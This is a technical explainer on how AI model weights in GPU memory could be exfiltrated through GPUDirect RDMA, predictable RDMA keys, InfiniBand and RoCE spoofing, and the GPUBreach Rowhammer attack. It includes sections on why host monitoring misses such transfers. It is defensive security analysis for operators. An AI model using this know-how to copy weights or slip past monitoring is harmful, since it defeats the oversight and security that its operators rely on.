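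*Secure address translation services using message authentication codes and invalidation tracking* (Koufaty, Kounavis and colleagues, 2021), an Intel patent, describes another design, which uses cryptography. The IOMMU attaches a message authentication code, a short tag that only someone with a secret key can compute, to each address it gives out, so a device can't make a valid tag for an address it never received. The IOMMU also has to track invalidations, because an old tag would otherwise still work after the kernel had revoked access.

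Operators can't count on any of these yet. A feature described in a patent or specification may not be in any processor on sale, and Linux must also support it. In January 2026, Gunthorpe said Linux might enable one of the ATS security features "someday", and Williams wrote of secure ATS as a future possibility. Lucero said IOMMU hardware can be configured to check translated PCIe requests, but didn't name a product.

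A processor with a permission table can use it to protect host memory, because the table is in the IOMMU's path. But in an AI server, the table can't check a translated request that a switch sends straight from a network card to a GPU.

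## How does GPUDirect RDMA expose GPU memory to a network card?

With GPUDirect RDMA, data can move between GPUs in different servers without going through main memory. A program first registers part of its GPU memory with the network card. The kernel and the GPU driver check this request once, and the card can then use the memory until the registration ends, without any software on the CPU checking individual transfers. At speeds that network cards already reach, copying a large GPU's entire memory would take about six seconds.

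### One transfer, step by step

Suppose a program wants to send 1 GiB of data from its GPU to another server:

1. **The program allocates GPU memory.** NVIDIA's CUDA library returns a GPU virtual address, and the GPU driver sets up the GPU's page tables so that this address leads to real GPU memory.
2. **The program asks to register the memory.** The request goes through an RDMA library to the network card's driver in the kernel.
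3. **The GPU driver pins the memory and maps it into a BAR.** Pinning keeps the data in place. The mapping gives each 64 KiB page an address that other PCIe devices can use, so 1 GiB needs 16,384 pages.
4. **The card's driver stores the addresses in the card.** It creates a memory region, which records the range and whether the card may read or write it. The program receives a key for the region.
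5. **The program starts the transfer.** It writes a command straight to the card, without calling the kernel.
6. **The card fetches the data.** It checks the command against the memory region, looks up the BAR addresses and sends PCIe read requests to them. The GPU returns the data, and the card sends it over the network.

The memory often stays registered long after the transfer. Pinning can take milliseconds, so NVIDIA advises communication libraries to keep memory pinned and reuse it. A library might wait to unpin its least recently used memory until the total amount pinned reaches a limit or the BAR runs out of space.

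The GPU driver also exposes more memory than the program registers, because it maps whole pages. If a program registers 100 KiB starting 10 KiB into a page, the driver maps two 64 KiB pages, or 128 KiB. The limits of the card's memory region can still match the registered range exactly, so the extra 28 KiB is at risk only if the card fails to enforce those limits.

On older GPUs, the size of the BAR limited how much GPU memory a network card could reach at once. On NVIDIA's Kepler GPUs, from the early 2010s, the smallest BAR was 256 MB, and the driver reserved 32 MB of that. Newer data-centre GPUs can expose far more. In *Why is my NVMe storage unsupported in GDS?*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user's test output shows a V100 with 32 GB of memory and a BAR of the same size.

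### nvidia-peermem and dma-buf

The GPU driver has to help with registration because Linux can't pin GPU memory in the usual way. The kernel function that pins main memory relies on a record for each page, and GPU memory usually has none (Xiong, *RDMA*, 2020). There are two ways to connect the GPU driver to the network card's driver.

The older one is nvidia-peermem, an NVIDIA kernel module. The program registers a GPU address as it would an address in main memory, and the module gets the BAR addresses from the GPU driver.

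The newer one is dma-buf, Linux's standard way for drivers to share buffers. The GPU driver exports the memory as a buffer and gives the program a file descriptor, a number that refers to the buffer. The program passes this number to the network card's driver, which imports the buffer.

NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA and GPUDirect Storage*, a guide for Kubernetes clusters, recommends dma-buf and lists the requirements for each:

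| | nvidia-peermem | dma-buf |
|---|---|---|
| GPU driver | Any supported version | The version with open-source kernel modules |
| GPU | Any data-centre GPU | Turing generation (2018) or newer |
| Linux kernel | No minimum | 5.12 or newer |
| Network driver | NVIDIA's own package | Linux's built-in driver or NVIDIA's package |
| Extra GPU module | Yes | No |

Linux distributions are moving the same way. According to Ubuntu's *NVIDIA GPUDirect over Infiniband Migration Paths*, nvidia-peermem is deprecated from kernel 6.8 onwards, although NVIDIA's network drivers and a special NVIDIA version of the kernel still support it.

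An administrator has to load nvidia-peermem, so leaving it unloaded used to be enough to turn GPUDirect RDMA off. On a server that meets the dma-buf requirements, a program can register GPU memory without that module, so the module's absence doesn't show that the network card can't access GPU memory.

A few NVIDIA machines, such as the DGX Spark desktop computer, support neither method. The Spark's CPU and GPU share one pool of memory, and according to NVIDIA's *CUDA* guide for the machine, PCIe devices can't coherently access the memory that CUDA allocates there.

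### Data Direct on the ConnectX-8

The ConnectX-8 has its Data Direct function because of a limit in the Grace CPU. NVIDIA's *Platform Software and Configuration* explains that direct transfers on Grace Blackwell servers would typically need ATS over PCIe, which Grace doesn't support. Grace does use ATS with its GPU, but over NVLink-C2C. Data Direct gives the card a short route to the GPU that doesn't need ATS over PCIe.

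Data Direct only performs DMA for the card's ordinary network function. It can't send or receive network traffic itself, and programs never open it as a device. A program requests it by setting a flag when registering a dma-buf, according to Hadas in *mlx5dv_reg_dmabuf_mr(3)*. Linux has supported Data Direct since version 6.12.

Registration takes more steps than usual because two PCIe functions are involved. A patch by Hadas, an NVIDIA engineer, describes them:

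1. The driver pins the buffer and maps it for the Data Direct function, so that any IOMMU permission belongs to the function that will send the requests.
2. It creates an internal key that translates positions in the buffer to the addresses Data Direct should use.
3. It creates a second key that points to the internal one, and gives only this second key to the program.

The internal key depends on a more powerful one. In the patches Romanovsky posted, the driver creates this key with read and write access to Data Direct's entire 64-bit address space and keeps it in a private protection domain, a group of resources inside the card that programs can't use. The program's own key limits the program to its buffer only if the card handles the chain of keys correctly. A flaw in that handling could expose much more than one buffer, although no such flaw is publicly known.

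An administrator who checks only the card's ordinary network function will miss the one that reads GPU memory.

### Who checks what?

| Part | At registration | During each transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Whether the program can use the card and the GPU | Nothing |
| GPU driver | Whether the memory belongs to the program | Nothing |
| GPU page tables | Which GPU memory is behind the program's address | The BAR mapping applies, but the program's own page tables don't |
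| Network card | Nothing, but it stores the region's limits | Whether the request has a valid key and stays within the region |
| IOMMU | Nothing, but the kernel may add a mapping for the card | The address, if the IOMMU is translating and the request passes through it |

The network card is therefore the only component that checks every request against what the program registered. If an attacker controls the card's firmware, that check gives no protection. The IOMMU may not help either, because many AI servers run it in passthrough mode or let switches send this traffic directly between the card and the GPU, bypassing the IOMMU.

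The GPU could provide a second limit, since a BAR address is only useful if it leads to memory. But the GPU driver function that pins memory for nvidia-peermem takes an address and a length, with no input identifying the card that will use the memory. The resulting BAR address could therefore work for any device whose requests can reach the GPU. For example, a compromised drive behind the same switch might read memory that a program registered only with its network card.

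Nothing checks whether a transfer makes sense. The network card treats a region the same way whether it holds temporary results or model weights, and it will send the whole region to an unfamiliar machine without checking the program's reason.

### When the program frees the memory or dies

With nvidia-peermem's original method, the GPU driver has to take memory back from the network card's driver if the program frees it without deregistering it first, and may also have to if the program exits early. The GPU driver calls a function in the network card's driver, which should wait for any transfers to finish and remove its references to the pages. The GPU driver then removes the BAR mapping.

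This last step doesn't require the card's cooperation. A compromised card could keep the old BAR address, but the address would no longer lead to the freed memory. If the driver later reuses that part of the BAR, though, the card could use the old address to reach the new data, which might belong to another program.

The handover is also hard to program correctly. In several versions of NVIDIA's driver, the kernel could crash if the GPU driver took memory back while the network driver was releasing it. NVIDIA fixed this in versions 525.105.17 and 535.14.

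Persistent mappings avoid the handover. According to the comments in NVIDIA's *nv-p2p.h*, the pages stay available until the network driver explicitly releases them. This should prevent the GPU driver from giving the memory to another program while the card is using it. However, freeing the memory doesn't end the card's access. Persistent mappings don't work with virtual GPUs or with MIG, NVIDIA's method for dividing a GPU into isolated parts.

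With dma-buf, whether the GPU driver can move a buffer or take it back depends on the network card. Xiong's original design allowed this but needed a card that supported on-demand paging. When the GPU driver moved a buffer or took it back, the network driver removed the old addresses from the card. If the card needed the buffer again, it requested the new addresses from its driver. Xiong chose this design because GPU drivers at the time moved a buffer to main memory when another driver pinned it, so the card could not have accessed the buffer in GPU memory.

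Linux now also supports pinned dma-bufs for RDMA, and Data Direct uses only these. Their memory is harder to reclaim. In a 2026 patch series, Romanovsky said the RDMA code for pinned buffers couldn't revoke access on request, so a driver trying to reclaim its memory could wait indefinitely. He proposed that VFIO, which gives virtual machines control of devices, should refuse to share memory with drivers that have this limitation. Applying the rule to every driver would break widely used transfers between GPUs and network cards, according to the discussion of an earlier version, Romanovsky's *[PATCH v2 0/4] dma-buf* (2026).

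Christian König, a kernel developer at AMD, rejected part of the plan in his reply to Romanovsky's *[PATCH v5 6/8] dma-buf* (2026). He wrote that the driver sharing the memory can request it back, but the driver using it decides when to release it. For security, this means an administrator can't assume that a card loses access as soon as the GPU driver asks for the memory back.

When a program dies, Linux closes its device files, and the network driver deletes the program's memory regions and releases the buffers. Killing a suspicious program should therefore end its registrations, as long as no other process is still using them. Killing the program doesn't stop a card with compromised firmware from trying the old addresses.

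### Who can register GPU memory?

To use GPUDirect RDMA, a program needs access to the GPU's device files, such as `/dev/nvidia0`, and to the network card's RDMA device file, such as `/dev/infiniband/uverbs0`, but it doesn't need administrator rights. AI training jobs that run across several servers often have this access.

NVIDIA gives an example for Kubernetes, software that runs programs in containers across a cluster. The example container requests one GPU, a shared RDMA device and `IPC_LOCK`, a Linux permission to lock memory in place. It doesn't request the much broader "privileged" mode. Two such containers on different servers transferred data between their GPUs at about 92 Gb/s.

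Withholding the RDMA device from a program blocks these transfers better than withholding `IPC_LOCK`, because the program then has no card to register memory with. Withholding `IPC_LOCK` isn't dependable, since a program without it can still lock a limited amount of memory.

Access to the devices doesn't let a program register another program's GPU memory. With nvidia-peermem, NVIDIA's driver normally accepts only requests from the process that owns the memory. An older method used two tokens, and any process that knew them could map the memory without further checks. One token is a random 64-bit number, so guessing it is impractical. NVIDIA deprecated the tokens in CUDA 6.0, but its driver still accepts them.

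With dma-buf, a program can pass a buffer's file descriptor to another process, which can then register the buffer without having allocated it. This is useful when separate programs handle computation and networking, but the process sending the data may then not be the one running the model.

Virtual functions give the host's administrator more control because NVIDIA leaves Data Direct off for them by default. To turn it on, the administrator has to detach the virtual function from its driver and use a separate tool. A tenant can still register its own GPU memory through the ordinary function if the platform supports this.

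GPUs can also be shared between virtual machines. A network card can directly access the part of GPU memory that belongs to a virtual GPU, according to the virtual GPU version of NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA and GPUDirect Storage*. The physical GPU must support SR-IOV, the standard behind virtual functions. On VMware's vSphere, NVIDIA also tells administrators to allow peer-to-peer traffic and relax ACS for it, which weakens the separation between devices.

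### Six seconds to copy a GPU

The amount of data in a GPU's memory isn't much of an obstacle to theft. Each GPU in the DGX B300 has 288 GB. At the 390 Gb/s that Yan measured with a 400 Gb/s card, the calculation is:

- 390 Gb/s ÷ 8 = 48.75 GB/s
- 288 GB ÷ 48.75 GB/s = 5.9 seconds

This assumes that all 288 GB is registered and reachable through the BAR. An ordinary program needs to register only the buffers it sends from or receives into, and these may not include the weights. An attacker who controls the program could register more, but one who controls only the card would be limited to the memory the BAR exposes at the time.

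Yan's test also wrote to GPU memory, but stealing weights requires reading it. NVIDIA warns that direct reads can be much slower on some processors when the data goes through the CPU.

The copy would take about 25 seconds at the 92 Gb/s of the Kubernetes example and just under 3 seconds at the full 800 Gb/s of a ConnectX-8. Each GPU in the DGX B300 has its own cluster network card, so an attacker might copy the memory of all eight GPUs at once, a total of 2.3 TB, in about six seconds at Yan's speed. They would need somewhere to store the data, such as another compromised server in the cluster.

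### What monitoring can see

Security software on the CPU may detect the registration, because that involves a call to the kernel. It won't detect the transfers that follow, because the program sends its commands directly to the card and the data doesn't enter main memory or the kernel's network code. A firewall or packet capture tool on the host therefore usually misses the traffic.

The CPU doesn't even have to start the transfer. NVIDIA's *Networking DOCA SDK Documentation* describes a way for code on a GPU to control RDMA transfers by itself. Monitoring the CPU for unusual activity would therefore reveal very little.

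The network card's own counters are more useful. On Linux, `port_xmit_data` and `port_rcv_data` record how much data each RDMA port has sent and received, in units of four bytes. They include RDMA traffic, but they don't show which program sent it or whether it came from a GPU. They are also accurate only if the card reports them correctly.

A monitor could miss a theft in a busy cluster even if its counters are accurate. If it reads them once a minute, copying 288 GB adds an average of 38 Gb/s over that minute, which may be small compared with normal training traffic. An attacker could also copy the data more slowly, which would take about 38 minutes at 1 Gb/s.

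`nvidia-smi`, NVIDIA's GPU monitoring tool, can show how much of the BAR is in use. A sudden increase could mean a program has registered a lot of memory. However, the figure includes space the driver reserves for itself, and it doesn't measure transfers.

`nvidia-smi` also reports PCIe traffic, but it's unclear whether this includes RDMA. In *Clarification on requirements for GPUDirect RDMA*, a 2021 forum thread, a user's software reported packets arriving in an A100's memory at nearly the network card's full speed, but `nvidia-smi` showed no PCIe traffic and the contents of the memory never changed. Another forum member didn't know whether the tool counted RDMA. Updating the server's firmware eventually fixed the transfers. The zero was probably correct, since no data had been reaching the GPU, but it doesn't show what the tool would report during a working transfer.

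### GPUDirect Storage

GPUDirect Storage, the equivalent for files, works with both remote storage and drives inside the server. The kernel still opens the file and checks the program's permissions. Data can move in both directions, so a program with write access to a drive could save GPU memory to a file. The original version requires NVIDIA's nvidia-fs kernel module and changes to the drive's driver. According to NVIDIA's *Getting Started with GPUDirect Storage*, a newer mode, available since version 12.8, can work without either. An administrator who relies on the per-GPU statistics from nvidia-fs could miss transfers that use the newer mode.

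## What stops another machine on the network from reading registered memory?

A remote machine can read a server's memory over RDMA only if a program on that server has registered the memory and the remote machine presents the right rkey, a 32-bit number. The server's network card checks the key and several other values before it sends the data. On cards from about 2020 and earlier, researchers could predict most of these values. They also found that ordinary users could insert requests into other people's connections.

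### Regions, queue pairs and protection domains

When a program registers a memory region, the card creates an lkey for the program's own transfers and an rkey for remote machines to use. The program also sets flags that control whether remote machines can read the region, write to it or perform atomic operations (reading and changing a value in one step). If the flag for remote reading is off, a remote machine can't read the region even with the rkey.

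Each end of an RDMA connection is a queue pair, made up of one queue for sending and one for receiving. The card gives each queue pair a 24-bit number.

A program assigns every queue pair and memory region to a protection domain, and a queue pair can only reach regions in its own domain. For example, a storage service could create a separate domain for each customer, so that one customer's rkey would be useless on another customer's connection. For finer control, a program can create a memory window, which covers part of a region. *sRDMA* (Taranov, 2021) notes that one type of window works with only a single queue pair.

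Before the first transfer, the two programs exchange queue pair numbers, memory addresses and rkeys, often over an ordinary TCP connection. *Bedrock*, by Xing, Hsu and colleagues, reports that the standard RDMA connection libraries don't encrypt this exchange, so anyone who captures it gets the rkey without guessing.

### One remote read, check by check

Suppose a program on server A wants to read 1 MiB from a region on server B. A's card sends a request containing B's queue pair number, a packet sequence number, the rkey, the starting address and the length. B's card then does the following:

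1. It checks the packet's checksums. These catch accidental damage, but the method for computing them is public, so a forger can produce valid ones.
2. It finds the queue pair with that number and checks that the sender's network address matches the one recorded for the connection.
3. It compares the sequence number with the one it expects next.
4. It checks that the queue pair allows remote reads.
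5. It looks up the rkey and checks that the region is in the queue pair's protection domain.
6. It checks that the region allows remote reads.
7. It checks that the whole 1 MiB is inside the region.

If every check succeeds, the card fetches the data by DMA and sends it to A. A translating IOMMU may check the card's DMA request, but it can't identify which remote machine asked for the data, so it allows requests for any region that the card may use.

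Memory that no program has registered has no rkey, so a remote machine can't request it. A remote machine can therefore reach model weights only if a program has registered the memory that holds them, for example to copy them to another server. But some programs register far more memory than they need. An RDMA feature called implicit on-demand paging lets a program register its entire address space at once. *ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021), a study of RDMA security, counts this feature among RDMA's weaknesses.

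Tsai and Zhang point out in *A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) that a server storing data for several clients can't tell which client read or changed the data, because the server's CPU takes no part in the access.

### ReDMArk and predictable keys

The card's checks are only useful if an attacker can't work out the right values. Tsai and Zhang registered 5,000 regions on each of three generations of ConnectX cards, from the ConnectX-3 to the ConnectX-5, and plotted the keys. The keys on all three showed clear patterns, and the first 500 rose in sequence. Each region's lkey was also identical to its rkey. They left it to others to build an attack.

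Rothenberger and colleagues found ten vulnerabilities and carried out six attacks, including unauthorised memory access. The table draws on their list and on Xing and colleagues' account of the results. Mellanox, now part of NVIDIA, made the ConnectX cards.

| Value the attacker needs | Length | Why it gave little protection |
|---|---|---|
| Queue pair number | 24 bits | Cards numbered queue pairs in order |
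| Packet sequence number | 24 bits | An attacker could try every value in 10 seconds on Mellanox cards and 23 seconds on Broadcom cards |
| rkey | 32 bits | Keys followed a pattern, and one generator served all protection domains |
| Memory address | 64 bits | Programs often allocated regions one after another |

A legitimate client of a server needs only the last two values to attack another client, because it already has a working connection. Protection domains should prevent this attack, but many open-source RDMA programs put every client in the same one. Memory windows were also unused in all 13 publicly available RDMA systems that Xing and colleagues examined. Much of this weakness is therefore in the software, and its developers could fix it without new cards.

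An attacker without a connection to the server needs all four values. In ReDMArk's injection attack, the attacker also needed administrator rights on their own machine to build packets that appeared to come from someone else.

### NeVerMore and shared cards

In *NeVerMore*, Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) described an attack that no longer needs administrator rights. The attacker has an ordinary account on one of the two connected machines and shares the victim's physical network card. Such sharing is common on private clusters, where several people run jobs on one server.

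The attack combines two design flaws. An RDMA packet carries the destination queue pair's number but not the sender's. The cards also let any program create a queue pair aimed at a destination that another program is already using. The receiving card therefore can't distinguish the attacker's packets from the victim's. Protection domains don't help, because the card treats the attacker's request as part of the victim's own connection.

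The attacker still needs the destination's queue pair number and the current sequence number. The researchers tested 31 cards of five models, three from Mellanox and two from Broadcom, and all assigned queue pair numbers in order from a low starting value after each reboot. The connection software chose its first sequence number at random, but the researchers' tool could try all 16.8 million possibilities in 1.6 seconds on a 25 Gb/s ConnectX-6 Dx. Trying every number also returns the counter to its original value, so the victim's connection continues normally.

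The researchers used this to attack NVMe over Fabrics, which lets a server use drives in another machine. An ordinary user could insert requests into the connection between the two machines, and so read and change data on the remote drive without permission from the operating system. The attack worked against the two most popular implementations, including the one in the Linux kernel. On an AI cluster that uses NVMe over Fabrics, file permissions might not protect weights stored on a network drive.

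The attack doesn't apply if the card gives each tenant a separate virtual function. Otherwise, a complete fix requires changing the packet format, such as by adding the sender's queue pair number.

Other attacks in the paper disrupt connections instead of reading memory. An administrator on another machine could send false congestion warnings, which cut one connection's throughput from 2,713 MB/s to 0.04 MB/s. An ordinary user could end a connection between two other machines by forging a disconnect request. Doing this repeatedly could stall a training run that depends on thousands of connections, but it would not give the attacker the model's weights.

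### What a wrong guess costs

If an attacker guesses a sequence number wrong, the card ignores the packet and keeps the connection open, so the attacker can try again. If the rkey is wrong, the card refuses the request. Under the InfiniBand standard, it also returns an error and shuts down a reliable connection, the type that remote reads normally use. An attacker who was guessing through their own connection then has to set it up again, while one who was using a victim's connection has broken it.

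The consequences of a wrong guess matter more than the length of the key. A random 32-bit key has about 4.3 billion possible values, so guessing the key to a particular region takes about 2.1 billion tries on average. NeVerMore's tool sent about 10 million requests per second, so this would take about three and a half minutes if wrong guesses had no consequences.

But if each guess needs a new connection, guessing a random key would take about 25 days. This estimate is based on a simpler version of the tool, which took 124 seconds to work through about 131,000 connections, or roughly 1 millisecond for each. The owner's software would also have to accept a new connection after every failed guess, which someone would probably notice.

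With predictable keys, the attacker may need only one or two tries. If the keys count upwards, the key just above or below that of a client's own region probably belongs to another region. A few broken connections could easily be mistaken for an ordinary network fault, especially because, according to Xing and colleagues, the card doesn't tell the receiving application about requests it refuses.

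NVIDIA says that InfiniBand hardware prevents unauthorised access, even during an active attack, by silently discarding packets with the wrong rkey. This protection works only if the attacker can't get or predict the right key.

### Pythia's timing attack

An attacker may be able to learn which memory another machine is using even if every check works. *Pythia*, by Tsai, Payer and Zhang, exploits the small, fast memory where a network card caches address translations and information about memory regions. When an entry isn't in this cache, the card has to fetch it from main memory, which takes longer.

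The experiment used three machines with 100 Gb/s ConnectX-4 cards: a server that shared its memory, a victim and an attacker. The attacker read many other pages of the server's memory until the server's card dropped its cached translation for the target page. The victim then had a 50% chance of reading that page. The attacker then read the page and measured the delay. A fast reply meant that the victim had read the page, which brought the translation back into the cache.

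The researchers worked out how the cache was organised, which let them do this with only 256 reads. Each attempt took 57 microseconds and was correct 97% of the time. The attack also worked on ConnectX-5 cards and on CloudLab, a shared research cloud, although the accuracy varied more there. On Crail, a data store that uses RDMA, an ordinary client could find out whether another client had read a particular item.

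Pythia doesn't reveal what the memory contains, and the attacker must already have permission to read the page. Predictable rkeys are a much bigger concern for an operator who mainly wants to protect model weights.

### Are newer cards safer?

The cards in these experiments were no newer than the ConnectX-6 Dx, and AI servers now use the ConnectX-8. It's unclear whether current cards still generate keys in a pattern. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025), which describes an open RDMA design for programmable network cards, still calls rkeys and sequence numbers insufficient, but it bases this on the earlier attacks. An operator can roughly test a card by registering a few hundred regions and looking for an obvious pattern in the keys, though finding none wouldn't prove that the keys are unpredictable.

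Recent work has paid more attention to tenants who slow each other down. *Noisy Neighbor* (2025) studies containers that exhaust the resources of a shared BlueField-3 card. *MTRDMA* (2026) limits how many queue pairs and regions each tenant can create, which cut the slowdown caused by one such attack from 94.5% to 0.08%. These limits keep a service running but don't stop anyone from using a stolen rkey.

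### InfiniBand's other keys

InfiniBand is a type of network built for RDMA, with its own switches and cards. It has several keys besides the rkey, and they protect different things:

| Key | Who sets it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Partition key (16 bits) | The subnet manager | Which machines can communicate with each other |
| Queue key (32 bits) | The program that creates the queue pair | Who can send it datagrams, which are messages sent without a connection |
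| Management key (64 bits) | The subnet manager | Who can change a device's network settings |
| rkey (32 bits) | The card that holds the region | Who can use the region |

Queue keys don't protect against remote reads, because they apply only to datagrams, which can only send and receive messages. Partition keys block remote reads between machines in different partitions, because the machines' cards reject each other's packets before checking the rkey. But all the machines in a training job have to communicate, so they normally share a partition.

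The subnet manager is software on a server or switch that finds the devices on the network, gives them addresses and decides which route their packets take. An attacker who controls it can move a machine into any partition, give it another machine's address or redirect traffic to it. The subnet manager doesn't hand out rkeys, so controlling it doesn't give the attacker immediate access to memory. But InfiniBand packets are normally unencrypted, and a redirected request contains a valid rkey, memory address and queue pair number. The attacker could copy these values and send requests using the victim's network address.

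Even without controlling the subnet manager, an attacker may be able to take over an address briefly. Taranov and colleagues found that an administrator on one server could change its InfiniBand address with a standard diagnostic tool. The subnet manager could take several seconds to correct the address, which was long enough to start inserting packets into another machine's connection. Management keys are meant to prevent unauthorised changes like this, so operators need to set them and keep them secret.

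### RDMA over Ethernet

Many AI clusters use RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet) instead. Its current version, RoCEv2, puts InfiniBand's RDMA messages inside UDP/IP packets. The queue pairs, protection domains and rkeys work the same way, so RoCE has the same weaknesses.

RoCE differs from InfiniBand mainly in how the network separates machines. It has no subnet manager, so operators rely on Ethernet switches and IP addresses. An administrator on a server can assign it another machine's IP address with an ordinary command, and nothing automatically changes the address back. Switches can block the resulting traffic by rejecting packets whose source address doesn't belong on the port where they arrive.

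This is especially important for cloud providers that rent out whole servers, because the tenant is then the administrator. Oracle, which rents out AI clusters, says providers of such servers should assume that tenants will try to exploit the network cards.

Xing and colleagues used programmable switches to check where each connection's packets enter the network, enforce rules about which client may use which memory, and log the accesses. The logs replace some of the records that the server's CPU can't keep, and RDMA ran at its normal speed in their tests. However, the switches have to read the RDMA headers, so they can't make these checks if the network cards encrypt those headers.

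### Encryption and authentication

RDMA has no encryption of its own, as *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) notes. Operators have to add it, and what they can use depends on the network:

- IPsec, a common standard for protecting IP traffic, can encrypt RoCE packets. Mellanox offered it in the ConnectX-6 Dx in 2020, with the card doing the work. It doesn't support native InfiniBand.
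- PSP is an encryption protocol from Google that also runs on the network card. According to *The Computer System Trail* (2026), many RDMA cards support hardware encryption of this kind.
- MACsec encrypts a single Ethernet link. Slides from Netdev, a Linux networking conference, describe its use with RDMA. The switch at the other end decrypts the traffic, so a compromised switch can still read it.
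- Ultra Ethernet, an industry specification published in 2025 for AI and supercomputer networks, includes optional encryption and authentication in the protocol itself.

Some research designs also add encryption. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* puts it in programmable switches. Taranov's sRDMA encrypts and authenticates individual RDMA connections and works with both InfiniBand and RoCE, but he built it on a programmable Broadcom card, not a standard one. sRDMA also extends the sequence number from 24 to 64 bits, because a card that sends 200 million packets per second uses up all the 24-bit numbers in about 80 milliseconds. An attacker could then replay an old packet whose number is valid again.

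It's unclear how many AI clusters encrypt their RDMA traffic. Operators may not have turned on encryption even if the card supports it, and *RoCE BALBOA* still describes exposed headers and data as a problem in the cloud. On native InfiniBand, programs can encrypt data themselves before a transfer. But Taranov notes that the CPU then has to do the encryption, which removes much of RDMA's advantage, and that encrypting the data doesn't prevent replayed requests.

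Encryption stops an outsider from reading rkeys off the network, and authentication stops them from forging packets, but neither necessarily protects users on the same machine from each other. Taranov and colleagues' injection attack still worked when they repeated it between two ConnectX-6 Dx cards with IPsec on. IPsec applied one policy to all RDMA traffic between the two IP addresses, so the card encrypted the attacker's packets like the victim's. PSP can use a separate key for each connection, which could avoid this problem.

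### A peer with a valid key

Encryption also can't stop a machine that is supposed to have access. Servers in a training job often give each other rkeys so that they can exchange data. An attacker who takes over one of them gets its rkeys, its open connections and the use of its encryption keys. Requests from that server then pass all the checks, and the other servers' network cards send the data.

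How much the attacker can read depends on what the other servers have registered. Programs can limit this by registering only the buffers they need to share, and by leaving remote reads disabled if other machines only need to write. Separate protection domains and memory windows can stop an rkey for one connection from working on another. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) recommends rkeys that cover little memory and expire quickly, so a stolen one is less useful.

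Shortening registrations conflicts with the advice to keep GPU memory registered for speed. A program that keeps its memory registered leaves its rkeys valid between transfers, when a hijacked server can use them without competing with normal traffic.

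## Can a hijacked GPU attack its host?

A hijacked GPU can attack its host on at least one workstation card, the NVIDIA RTX A6000. In 2026, researchers showed that an ordinary program on that card could rewrite the GPU's page tables, read another program's model weights and take over the host, even with the IOMMU on. They haven't shown the full attack on the GPUs in large AI servers, but the last step, taking over the host, exploits a flaw in NVIDIA's driver that doesn't depend on the GPU model.

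### How a GPU page table leads to host memory

Each program on a GPU has its own page tables. These are in GPU memory, but their entries can also point to host memory, so that code on the GPU can use data stored there. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, describe what the entries contain. An access works like this:

1. Code on the GPU reads or writes a virtual address.
2. The GPU's MMU follows the page tables to the entry for that address.
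3. The entry gives a page number, some permission bits and a two-bit field called the aperture, which determines whether the page is in GPU memory or host memory.
4. If the page is in host memory, the GPU sends a DMA request for it.
5. A translating IOMMU treats the address as an IOVA and checks it. Without one, the GPU reaches that physical address directly.

Anyone who can change these entries can therefore choose where the GPU's DMA goes. A CUDA program normally can't change them, because none of its virtual addresses maps to the tables. But the tables are in the same memory chips as the program's own data, which gives the program another way to reach them.

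### GPUBreach

Like Thunderhammer, GPUBreach uses Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by rapidly accessing nearby rows. In GPUBreach, a program running on the GPU makes these accesses.

*GPUHammer* (2025), by three of the same researchers, was the first to do this on a separate graphics card. It produced eight bit flips in an A6000, and similar flips made machine learning models less accurate. GPUBreach instead flips bits in page tables.

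The attacking program needs no administrator rights. It gets the driver to put one of its page tables in a row that contains a bit it can flip, next to rows that hold its own data. It then repeatedly accesses its own rows until the bit flips, which changes the page number in a page table entry so that the entry leads to a different page. It then gets the driver to put a second page table in that page. The program now has a virtual address that leads to one of its own page tables, so it can write any entries it likes.

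The driver makes this harder by initially keeping page tables away from programs' data. Once the tables' original area is full, it puts new ones in the same part of memory as the data. Filling that area would normally take about 256 GB of data, but the A6000 has only 48 GB of memory. The researchers reduced this to about 1 GB with unified virtual memory (UVM), a feature that moves data between the CPU and GPU automatically.

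The researchers spent about 21 hours testing six of the card's memory banks and found 34 bits that flipped, nine of which they could use in the attack. The attack then took 17 seconds on average.

The program could now read and write all of the card's memory, including the data of other programs sharing the GPU. The researchers used this in several ways:

- **Model weights.** They copied the weights of language models with about 7 billion parameters while the models were running. A complete copy took about a minute and a half. By comparing statistics for each layer with those of known models, they could tell which of four model families a copy came from. They didn't try to run the copied models.
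- **Encryption keys.** They stole a private key from NVIDIA's cuPQC encryption library in 44 of 1,000 attempts, although the key was in GPU memory for less than a millisecond each time.
- **Program code.** They changed one instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix calculations. This cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. Checking the weights wouldn't reveal the change, because the weights were intact.

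### Why the IOMMU didn't help

The program could also point its page table entries at host memory. The IOMMU blocked access to most of that memory, but a GPU needs to reach some of it to work. NVIDIA's driver keeps several buffers in the accessible part, and a management processor on the GPU uses them to send the driver messages and error reports.

The program wrote its own messages into one of these buffers. The researchers' summary in The Hacker News (2026) describes the target as "the GPU driver's own buffers". The IOMMU allowed the write because it checks only which device sent a request and which page it is for, and the GPU had permission to access that page. It can't distinguish a request sent by the management processor from one sent by a user's program.

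The driver trusted the messages because only the management processor was supposed to write them. Each message includes a length, and the driver copied that much data into its own buffer without checking that it would fit. A false length made the driver overwrite a neighbouring record, which held an address that the driver would soon write to. By changing that address, the researchers could make the driver write a value they chose almost anywhere in the kernel's memory. They used this to give their program root access, or full administrator control of the host.

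The IOMMU couldn't stop that last write because the CPU made it while running the driver. Strict invalidation wouldn't have helped either, since the driver was still using the shared buffer. Network drivers that trust their cards have the same weakness, but exploiting it there takes a malicious or compromised card, while this attack needed only an ordinary user's program.

Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where NVIDIA's driver uses values from the GPU without checking them. Some of these places had a check that ran only in debug builds of the driver.

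The attack has several requirements:

- **The attacker can run CUDA code on the GPU.** The researchers had in mind a workstation, or a server whose users share a GPU through containers. If a virtual machine has the whole GPU, the driver is in that virtual machine's kernel, so the same attack should give control of the virtual machine but not the host.
- **Error correction (ECC) is off.** ECC can slow these cards by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of their memory. The researchers found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 or A4000 cards with it off by default.
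- **UVM is on.** Some virtual GPU setups turn it off.
- **The attacker knows some kernel addresses.** Linux randomises these, and the researchers assumed that an attacker would learn them through a separate attack.

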